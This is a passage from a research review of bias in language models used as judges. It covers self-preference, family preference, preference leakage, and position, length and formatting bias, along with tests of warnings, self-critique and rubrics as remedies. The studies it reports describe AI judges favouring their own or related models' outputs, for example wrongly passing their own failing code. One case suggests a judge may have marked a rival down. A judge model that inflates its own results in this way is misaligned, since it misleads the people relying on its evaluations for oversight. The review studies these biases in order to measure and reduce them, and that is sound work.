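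Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured self-preference in eight models and found it particularly strong in GPT-4. The judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. On this account, self-preference is a side effect of a general preference for familiar text.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether the same idea explains family preference. They recorded the probabilities that the judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families.

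They then estimated the same-family effect with and without this information, using a regression that also controlled for the answers' quality and length. Without the information, the same-family coefficient was 0.299, meaning the odds of support were about 35% higher for the judge's own family. With it, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds, but was still statistically significant.

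Awuni and colleagues treat the 61% as a description of how closely familiarity and family preference are related, not as the share of the preference that familiarity causes. They do so because adding a variable to a regression of this kind can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons, and because some other property of the text, such as a clear structure, could make it both easier to predict and better liked. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

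Pombal and colleagues concluded that perplexity does not explain self-preference. They sorted all outputs into four groups by their perplexity for the judge and calculated the ratio of false passes within each group. If perplexity were the whole cause, the ratio should be 1 when a judge's own outputs are compared with others of similar perplexity. In the group with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Few of the judges' own outputs fell into the other three groups, so the ratios there are unreliable.

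These results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies find that some bias remains after accounting for perplexity, and neither shows that perplexity is irrelevant. Sorting into four groups also controls for perplexity only roughly, because a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones in the lowest group. The tasks differ too. Judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues chose between open-ended answers, where a pleasant or familiar style can decide the verdict. On LiveCodeBench, the judge has to work out whether code passes a particular test, and a misunderstanding shared with the generator may matter more than style.

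Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as the explanation. They first had the judges score all 300 selections without labels. Each model had a recognisable pattern of choices, and a simple classifier could name the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers reason that if judges favour what is familiar, they should have favoured selections that followed their own pattern.

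Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. But good selections scored well with most judges, and the average advantage was only 0.18 points after adjusting for each selector's quality and each judge's strictness. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

This is good evidence that judges do not automatically favour their own work, but it is a poor test of the perplexity explanation. Every selection consisted of sentences from the same list, in random order, so a judge had little reason to find the wording of its own selection easier to predict. The experiment removed the difference in predictability that Wataoka and colleagues consider responsible for the bias, and the bias disappeared, which if anything favours their explanation.

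The average effect was near zero, but it differed widely between judges. When the researchers let the effect vary by judge, its standard deviation was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. Some judges may well have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

### Shared standards and style

A model could also favour its own answers because it writes and grades using the same learned idea of a good answer. If it has learned to put a caveat in every medical answer, it may reward caveats when grading and mark down answers without them. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues found that both the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training affect self-preference, which fits this explanation.

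The story experiment counts against a broad version of this explanation. The selections contained no prose by the models, but they reflected each model's idea of which elements belong in a good story. On average, the judges gave no extra credit to selections that matched their own choices. This could mean that models share standards of style more than of content. It could also mean that the task did not connect selecting and judging closely enough, since the models selected elements for their usefulness in a story and then judged them on qualities such as originality.

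The clearest evidence on style comes from research on models that learned from a judge's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had a further model, Qwen 3 8B, rewrite answers before judging, with instructions to neutralise one feature and keep the meaning. They measured how strongly two judges each favoured the model trained on their own type of answer:

| Feature removed | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
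|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style, such as tone and sentence rhythm | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing style or format nearly halved the bias for one pair and reduced it by about a fifth for the other. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, because any text Qwen rewrites will take on some of its writing patterns. A substantial bias remained after each change, though the researchers removed only one feature at a time.

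Awuni and colleagues found no relation between family preference and style similarity, which seems to contradict this. They measured similarity with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its general meaning and style. They note that this measure does not capture features such as lists, markdown or hedging, so it may have missed the details that influence judges most.

### Lineage and preference leakage

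Family preference can be seen as a special case of a wider preference for models with a shared lineage. Two models share a lineage if they have the same base model or training data, or if one learned from the other's outputs. This last connection is common because developers often train smaller models on a strong model's answers. It can link models from different companies, and outsiders may have no way of knowing about it.

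Li and colleagues use the term *preference leakage* for cases where a judge overrates a model because that model learned from the judge or one of its relatives. To measure this bias, they collected answers to the same 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. Neither small model had earlier instruction training, which could have passed on another chatbot's tendencies. The three large models then compared the answers of these "students" on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

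Suppose that judges 1 and 2 compare their students. Let $w_{11}$ be the win rate that judge 1 gives its own student and $w_{12}$ the win rate that judge 2 gives that same student. The definition of the leakage score simplifies to

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{11}-w_{12}}{w_{11}+w_{12}} + \frac{w_{22}-w_{21}}{w_{22}+w_{21}}\right)$$

where the second fraction does the same for judge 2's student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, with no ties, both fractions are 0.2 and the leakage score is 20%. For two equally good students, each judge is then 10 points away from the fair result of 50%.

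With Mistral as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that produced the training data:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Example | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o writes the data and judges | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | GPT-4o judges; its student writes the data, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
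| Inheritance, same instructions | GPT-4o judges; its student writes the data, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same series | GPT-4o writes the data; GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-4o writes the data; GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiments, the model under test learned from the judge's student and never saw an answer by the judge, yet the judge still favoured it almost as strongly. Belonging to the same family mattered much less than learning from the judge's text, whether directly or through another model. However, the 2.8% figure may underestimate the bias towards distantly related models in general. The judges in that condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker, and their less reliable verdicts could have hidden some of the bias.

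Leakage also depends on how the student learns. It was 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of existing answers and the student learned from those choices. Training on the large models' own answers caused much more leakage. This suggests that leakage comes mainly from style, because a shared idea of what makes a good answer should also pass through the choices. But leakage may also have been lower simply because learning from choices changed the students less. Mixing the judge's answers with text by people or other models reduced leakage roughly in proportion, but no share of the judge's answers was small enough to eliminate it.

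One pair of judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no leakage, with a score of −0.1% when Mistral was the student and 1.7% when Qwen was. However, the score measures only how far two judges disagree about the same students, so it would also be near zero if both judges favoured the same style more than human readers do.

Human verdicts provide a partial check. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people preferred the other answer than when they preferred the related model's. This is evidence of a real bias, though the related models' answers may also have had other features that mislead judges, such as greater length.

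Leakage is difficult to reconcile with self-recognition as the main cause, because the judges favoured answers that they could not reliably identify. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small text classifier, however, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers did differ consistently. The bias was weakest on mathematics questions and stronger on programming and writing, as the shared-standards explanation predicts.

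The clinical study points in the same direction. Ansari and colleagues found that judges from a family ranked that family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it can't by itself show a preference for a sibling. Combining it with the average of 1.22 for a judge's own answers gives a rough estimate, though. Let $b$ be the number of positions by which a judge ranks its own answer higher than judges from other families do, and $s$ the number by which its sibling ranks that same answer higher. One of the seven outside judges is the sibling, so

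$$b - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{b+s}{2} = 1.27$$

This gives about 1.4 positions for $b$ and 1.2 for $s$. A judge favours its sibling's answers nearly as much as its own, so most of what looks like self-preference in this study is family preference. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues' two Claude judges were also about equally lenient towards themselves and each other. Claude Haiku 4.5's false-pass ratio was 1.71 for its own failures and 1.70 for those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small Qwen 3 4B, by contrast, had ratios of 2.21 for its own failures and 1.41 for those of its relatives.

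A judge from another company is therefore a sensible choice, but it may still be biased if the models share training data, which most developers do not disclose. Similar behaviour may be a better guide to this bias than the company name. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour functionally similar models, according to a summary by Awuni and colleagues. Functional similarity concerns how models respond to the same inputs, so a developer can estimate it by comparing their answers, without knowing how either model was trained.

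## Do warnings, reasoning steps and general rubrics reduce the biases?

The easiest way to correct a judge is to change its instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers, write a rationale before the verdict, and penalise unnecessary length. The default MT-Bench prompt already included warnings about order and length in 2023, but position bias persisted. Newer experiments test warnings, reasoning and rubrics on stronger models, mostly against position, length and formatting bias.

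### A warning before the verdict, or a critique after it

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two remedies for seven biases. Their judges were Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B. Under the standard prompt, a judge picked an answer without explaining its choice and had only a general instruction to avoid bias. One remedy was a warning that named and described a single bias, with an instruction to discount it.

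In the self-critique, the judge first gave a verdict under the standard prompt. The same model then received that verdict with a definition of the bias, and reasoned about whether the bias had influenced the verdict. Finally, it read its critique and chose again.

Each test had 500 items. The score for position is order consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after a swap. For the other biases, it is the share of items on which the judge picks the correct answer despite a misleading feature. To build three of the tests, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite wrong answers with invented citations, confident wording or textbook-style layout, and make the right answers casual, hesitant or plain. The table gives the change from the standard prompt in percentage points:

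| Misleading feature | Warning: Claude | Warning: gpt-oss | Warning: Gemma | Critique: Claude | Critique: gpt-oss | Critique: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answers | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.7 | +4.4 | −1.8 | +4.1 |
| Length | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +4.6 | +0.8 | +15.2 |
| Formatting | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +4.4 |
| Claimed majority opinion | +1.4 | +0.6 | +5.6 | +2.0 | +4.4 | +6.0 |
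| Positive tone | +4.4 | −0.2 | +2.3 | +3.4 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| Fabricated citations | +11.8 | +11.6 | +23.8 | +5.6 | +11.2 | +14.6 |
| Confident wording | 0.0 | +3.6 | +3.6 | +0.4 | +3.8 | +3.4 |

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 combinations. The largest gain was Gemma's on length, from 0.764 to 0.916. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position, which fell from 0.800 to 0.782. Three of the 20 gains amount to four items or fewer, but chance is unlikely to produce so many changes in the same direction.

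Yin and colleagues also report consistent improvements from the warning, but in their figures 13 combinations improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same. The warning worked best against fabricated citations, where Claude's score rose from 0.788 to 0.906 and Gemma's from 0.510 to 0.748. On length and formatting, no score moved by more than 1.2 points, and five of the six changes were for the worse.

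The warning about position lowered Claude's order consistency from 0.874 to 0.856. That is a net loss of nine consistent pairs and may be noise, since three runs of nearly the same self-critique on Claude gave 0.912, 0.918 and 0.926. The warning's wording may also have contributed, because it described position bias only as a preference for the first answer and told the judge to reconsider if it was leaning that way. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no net slot preference in Claude Opus 4.6, so this instruction could have pushed it towards the second answer. Knowing which slot the inconsistent verdicts favoured would settle the question, but Yin and colleagues don't report it.

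On fabricated citations, the warning worked better than the self-critique for all three judges. Claude got 106 of the 500 items wrong under the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of these and, going by the final score, introduced 3 new errors. The self-critique corrected only 28. In the typical failure, the critique correctly identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. The critique prompt asks the judge to explain why it chose an answer, and the judge can often give an innocent reason for a wrong choice. The warning instead tells the judge to look only at the facts.

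### Fewer errors or less bias?

Five of the seven tests use mathematics or factual questions with a known correct answer. This makes scoring easy, but it mixes two kinds of failure that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They define a judgment error as one caused by a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, as when a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36, and a judgment bias as one caused by an irrelevant feature such as tone or length. To separate the two, they measure bias only on pairs that the judge got right before they added the feature.

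Yin and colleagues do not make this separation, so Gemma's 0.764 on length may include plain arithmetic mistakes. The self-critique also let the judge reason, while the standard prompt allowed only a verdict, and that reasoning could have corrected such mistakes.

A further test on Claude suggests that extra reasoning isn't the whole explanation. The length score rose only from 0.940 to 0.948 when the critique prompt mentioned "any systematic bias" without naming one, compared with 0.986 when it named length. The general critique also produced only about a third of the specific critique's gain on fabricated citations, though it did as well on position. Yin and colleagues conclude that a general critique is nearly as effective as a specific one, but this doesn't hold for length.

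The tests also can't detect overcorrection. In the citation, confidence and formatting tests, the misleading feature always appears in the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score on the citation test, but it would also reject good medical answers that cite real trials. Detecting this would require items in which the correct answer is the one with citations.

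A judge can also score well on a test that pits correctness against formatting and still have a strong formatting bias. A clear difference in correctness can outweigh a preference for layout that would still decide between two good answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer over the better-formatted one 97.6% of the time, even under the standard prompt. But when Soumik gave judges two versions with the same content, an older Claude model strongly preferred the formatted one.

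Self-preference was not among the seven biases. Yin and colleagues did test whether Claude favoured its own earlier verdicts when reviewing them. They described the verdict under review as either Claude's own or another model's, and the scores differed by at most 0.8 points. This result is reassuring about the critique step, but the test doesn't show whether a judge favours an answer it wrote.

### A general rubric on its own

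Soumik compared four remedies on 400 MT-Bench pairs with human verdicts. One was a rubric with five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth), each scored from 1 to 5, but the judge chose the winner separately and did not have to add up its scores. The others were step-by-step analysis before the verdict, judging in both orders and counting disagreements as ties, and a combination of all three. Comparing each remedy with a baseline prompt on five judges gave 20 comparisons.

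The rubric alone, one of the remedies in those 20 comparisons, did not significantly improve any judge. Agreement with human verdicts rose by 2.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B and by 2.0 for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not change for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 1.0 for GPT-4o. The sample was only large enough to detect gains of about 4 to 5 points or more, so the rubric may still help slightly.

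On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, the rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. This drop was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests but not after. The other four judges' accuracy changed by at most 2 points. Step-by-step analysis helped Claude much more on this benchmark, raising its accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

Five improvements on MT-Bench were significant before correction:

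| Judge and remedy | Gain in agreement | p, regression | p, McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combination | +11.5 points | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combination | +7.5 | < 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step analysis | +7.3 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both orders | +4.7 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, combination | +4.5 | 0.011 | 0.045 |

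The paper says in some places that two of these results survive correction and in others that three do, depending on the statistical test. The Holm–Bonferroni method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. To survive, Claude's result for step-by-step analysis must be below the third threshold, 0.05/18 = 0.0028. Its p-value passes in the regression (0.0009) but fails in McNemar's test (0.004), which uses only the pairs where two methods differ in correctness. The two combined remedies survive with either test.

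### Higher agreement without less bias

Agreement can rise simply because a judge declares more ties. The human verdicts included 97 ties among the 400 pairs, while most of the judges called fewer than 20 under the baseline prompt. Judging in both orders adds ties, and some of those will match a human tie. The next table compares the baseline with the combined remedy. Its last column is the bias score on expanded answers, which is positive when a judge prefers the longer text:

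| Judge | Agreement with people | Ties in 400 pairs | Preference for longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 98 → 50 | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 17 → 65 | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 14 → 80 | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 14 → 83 | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 12 → 62 | +0.40 → +0.32 |

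For Flash and Llama, the extra ties could account for the entire gain in agreement with people. Flash agreed with people on 30 more pairs and declared 48 more ties, but Soumik does not report how many of those pairs people also called ties. GPT-4o declared 69 more ties and its agreement barely rose, so extra ties don't guarantee higher agreement.

Claude's gain came instead from step-by-step analysis making it better at picking the winner that people picked. With step-by-step analysis alone, it declared only 14 ties and matched people on 261 pairs, so at least 247 of those matches were pairs on which both named the same winner. Under the baseline prompt, which produced more ties, Claude matched people on only 232 pairs, ties included.

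Soumik found no remedy that reduced length bias across all the judges. The combined remedy shifted four of the five judges towards longer text, including all three whose agreement rose significantly. Two of the rubric's criteria, completeness and reasoning depth, could lead judges to reward length, but the rubric can't be the only reason, because step-by-step analysis without it moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26. The individual shifts are uncertain, since each judge saw only 50 pairs, and the baseline and step-by-step runs showed each pair in only one order.

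Formatting bias responded somewhat better to reasoning. Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If neither judge declared ties, these scores would mean that Claude still picked the formatted version about 75% of the time and Gemini 80%, compared with 57% for Soumik's two human annotators. The combined prompt lost this benefit, with scores of 0.73 for Claude and 0.74 for Gemini.

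### Are reasoning models less biased?

Many recent models can write out long reasoning before they answer, without being told to. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with its reasoning mode on and off to test whether such reasoning makes a judge fairer.

Reasoning raised order consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% on RewardBench. When another model had padded the worse answer, the score for resisting the extra length rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. The gain in order consistency was concentrated in one category:

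| RewardBench category | Order consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% → 95.3% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 72.8% → 80.0% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 88.9% → 93.4% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning, such as mathematics and code | 76.4% → 96.4% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

The judge became steadier mainly where it also became more accurate. On ordinary chat, where it already did well, reasoning changed nothing.

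Jayarao and colleagues also tried a separate written rubric for each category with the reasoning mode off. On safety questions, the rubric raised accuracy to 95.3%, higher than with the reasoning mode. Safety verdicts depend on a policy, such as when a refusal is appropriate, and a rubric can state that policy. In the reasoning category, accuracy with the rubric was only 78.5%, because an instruction to look for correct mathematics doesn't make a judge better at mathematics. Jayarao and colleagues did not measure bias under the rubrics.

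Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models favour the later answer, but their figures show a larger bias in a related model without long reasoning. Averaged over four sets of human preferences, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 picked the answer people preferred 70% of the time when it came first and 81% when it came second. For DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the long reasoning, the figures were about 55% and 89%, a gap about three times as large.

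On multiple-choice chemistry questions with ten options, R1 scored 92% when the right option came first and 91% when it came last, while V3 scored 57% and 37%. R1 could apparently work out most of the answers, so position had little effect on its choices.

Reasoning also brought a new weakness. When Wang, Lou and colleagues inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers, the DeepSeek models shifted further towards the second. They suggest that training on text in which reasoning leads to a conclusion teaches a model to treat whatever comes later as more carefully considered. V3 showed the same pattern, so the cause may be training data that the two models share.

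### Why instructions work on some biases and not others

Yin and colleagues think that judge models already contain knowledge about these biases but don't use it unless prompted. This explanation fits fabricated citations well, because the citation is visible in the text, the warning names it, and the judge often has the knowledge to tell that the claim is false. Wang, Lou and colleagues found that a warning also helped when judges were told that a majority preferred the wrong answer. On one preference dataset, it raised their average accuracy from 47% to 66%.

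The same warning also told judges to pay equal attention to every position, but this had little effect. Average accuracy on that dataset fell from 70% to 68% when the right answer came first and stayed at 74% when it came second. This result is less certain because the paper gives two figures, 59% and 69%, for DeepSeek-V3's accuracy without the warning when the right answer came first. If 59% is correct, the warning cut V3's gap between the two positions from 20 points to 10.

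Warnings about position are likely to help less. A judge that reads a pair once can't detect its own position bias, because it would also need its verdict on the other order. The warning also leaves the causal mask in place.

Instructions can still make verdicts steadier by strengthening the judge's preference for the better answer. In the *BayesJudge* model, GPT-4o-mini's bias towards the second slot ($\beta = -0.57$) matters less as its preference $\theta$ grows:

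| Preference for answer A | A wins when first | A wins when second |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0.3$ | 37% | 85% |
| $\theta = 1$ | 70% | 96% |

With the weak preference, which answer is more likely to win depends on the order. If the judge works through the problem and $\theta$ rises to 1, answer A is more likely to win in both orders, even though $\beta$ is the same. This would explain why Qwen's order consistency rose so much on mathematics and code. It also means reasoning should help least when two answers are equally good, because there is no hidden error to find.

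Length and formatting fall between these cases. Both are visible in the answers, so a warning can refer to them directly, and a critique that mentions length can help when the longer answer contains a mistake. When both answers are correct, the judge must decide whether the extra paragraph or the headings are useful to the reader. If it learned in training that they usually are, more reasoning may only produce more arguments for the same preference.

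A visible and clearly irrelevant cue can still affect a judge's score after a warning. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score one summary from 0 to 5, with or without a note that it was a revision and had earlier received a low score. The note lowered the new score by 0.43 points. With a warning to disregard such notes, the drop was 0.46, and with step-by-step analysis it was 0.63. With the warning, the new score no longer depended on the value of the earlier one, but the note's presence still lowered it.

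In a separate task, GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into compliance categories that people had already assigned. An incorrect earlier label reduced its accuracy by 7.8 points, and the warning eliminated that loss. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that developers need to validate a remedy on the model and task they intend to use it for. Where the workflow allows, leaving the old score out of the prompt is safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

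## Do explicit criteria remove self-preference?

Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges still favour their own outputs when a criterion seems to leave no room for favouritism, such as whether an answer contains a comma. They used twelve models, each as both generator and judge: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models, GPT-5 and its open-weight relative GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

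Two of the three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each hidden test became a criterion, giving 5,685 criteria for 177 problems. The judge reads the code and predicts whether it passes the test, and running the code gives the reference verdict. A program can't check HealthBench's physician-written criteria, so the reference verdict there is a majority vote of five of the models.

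The table gives each judge's ratio of false passes, where 1 means no self-preference, with 95% intervals:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
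| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
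| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only Gemma 27B's and Qwen 235B's are significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 failures of its own, 7 of which it wrongly passed. Some of the small ratios are weak evidence against self-preference, because the judges miss nearly every failure. Gemma 4B wrongly passed 141 of its own 143 failures, but it also passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own.

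On LiveCodeBench, eight judges have ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38%, but an average of only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. Claude Haiku also wrongly passed 38% of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.71 because it passed 22% of unrelated models' failures too. Measured in percentage points, GPT-5's gap is still by far the largest, at 36. GPT-oss-120B's gap of 17 points is about the same as Haiku's 16, although its ratio is more than three times as high as Haiku's.

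The intervals for LiveCodeBench are probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues resampled individual verdicts, but one bug can make a program fail many tests, and a judge that overlooks the bug will get all of them wrong. With about 32 tests per problem, GPT-5's 337 failures may come from only a few dozen programs.

Qwen 235B's ratio below 1 is weak evidence of fairness because the ratio counts only undeserved passes. This judge got only 65% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts right, and nearly all of its mistakes were rejections of working code. The ratio also can't show whether a judge helps itself by marking rivals down. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, contains a possible case of this. With the models' names hidden, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of three judges to rank its own runs first. It scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15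 and 8.29.

### Are a strong model's failures harder to spot?

GPT-5 solves most of the programming problems, so its remaining failures may be subtle ones that any judge would miss. The next table gives the results of the difficulty check by Pombal and colleagues for the four best generators. Its rows group the outputs by the share of verdicts that the twelve judges got right:

| Verdicts correct | GPT-5 | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3 235B |
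|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% (hardest) | 13.74 (9.94–19.29) | 1.13 (0.59–1.84) | 1.86 (1.56–2.14) | 0.78 (0.40–1.23) |
| 60–70% | 14.66 (8.94–21.48) | 1.98 (0.83–3.24) | 1.33 (1.11–1.60) | 0.93 (0.58–1.38) |
| 70–80% | 7.36 (1.50–15.55) | 3.98 (1.48–7.33) | 2.06 (1.45–2.89) | 0.25 (0.06–0.61) |
| 80–90% (easiest) | 0.00 | 7.35 (1.34–21.10) | 2.76 (0.89–5.22) | 2.28 (0.79–4.49) |

Difficulty explains part of GPT-5's ratio of 20, but a large preference remains in three groups. About a fifth of its failures were easy to grade, and it passed none of those by mistake. Claude Sonnet's preference is much smaller and more even. Qwen 235B still shows no general preference for its own code.

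The evidence for GPT-oss-120B is less clear. Pombal and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays high across the groups for every model except Qwen 235B, but GPT-oss's intervals include 1 in the two hardest groups shown here. In a still harder group, where judges were right 40–50% of the time, its ratio was 8.36. Its self-preference is probably real but varies widely between groups.

A stricter comparison uses only tests that GPT-5 and one rival both failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude Sonnet's, and 12.3 times as likely to wrongly pass its own as Qwen 235B's. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so this control is weaker than giving both models the same wrong answer. But GPT-5's bugs would have to be much harder to spot than Claude's to explain a fivefold difference.

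More reasoning did not eliminate self-preference on IFEval. Claude Sonnet graded 84% of the criteria correctly at its default setting and 92% at low, medium or high reasoning effort, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. The extra reasoning apparently removed more of its mistakes about other models' outputs than about its own. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every setting.

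### How a judge misapplies an objective criterion

A judge that grades a program without running it can only predict whether the program meets a criterion, even if the criterion is objective. Suppose a test requires a program to turn 2.5 into 3, and the program uses Python's built-in `round` function. Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so the program returns 2 and fails. If a model wrote the program as though `round` returned 3, it will make the same error when it grades the code, and mark the test as passed. A judge that applies Python's rule correctly will mark it as failed.

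*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines judges that grade answers against their own idea of the right answer. These judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models. Some also greatly overstated the accuracy of other models from the same provider.

Shared mistakes may also explain why GPT-oss-120B's ratio on LiveCodeBench was higher for GPT-5's failures (8.95) than for its own (5.97). If the two models learned similar misconceptions about code, GPT-oss would miss many of GPT-5's bugs even though it didn't write the programs. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5's bugs are harder to find.

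Output length matters too. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. A judge has more steps to trace in a long program and more chances to repeat a wrong assumption, though long programs are probably also written for harder problems.

Better wording can't fix this kind of error, because the test was already precise. If a program can check a criterion, it makes sense to run the program and leave the judge only the criteria that need judgment.

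### What happens with physicians' criteria

For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also measured how far self-preference moves a model's total score. They subtracted the panel's score for each generator from each judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove its general leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points and Gemma 4B gave itself 10.9.

Gemma 4B's scoring errors nearly erased a big difference in quality. The panel scored GPT-5 at 71.2 and Gemma 4B at 47.7. Gemma 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points and underrated GPT-5 by 12.5, so its scores put the two models within 0.1 points of each other.

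Poor discrimination may explain some of this, since a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will pull all scores towards the middle. The other small judges also underrated GPT-5, by 5 to 8 points. But the panel scored the two Llama generators even lower than it scored Gemma 4B, and Gemma 4B overrated them by less than 2 points. It gave 8.5 extra points to its sibling Gemma 12B, an average generator, which looks like family preference. Poor discrimination can't explain GPT-5's bonus to itself, because it would have lowered GPT-5's high score.

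The Llama judges show no such bias. Scout overrated itself by 2.6 points, but five judges from other families overrated it by more. Maverick gave itself almost the same score as the panel did.

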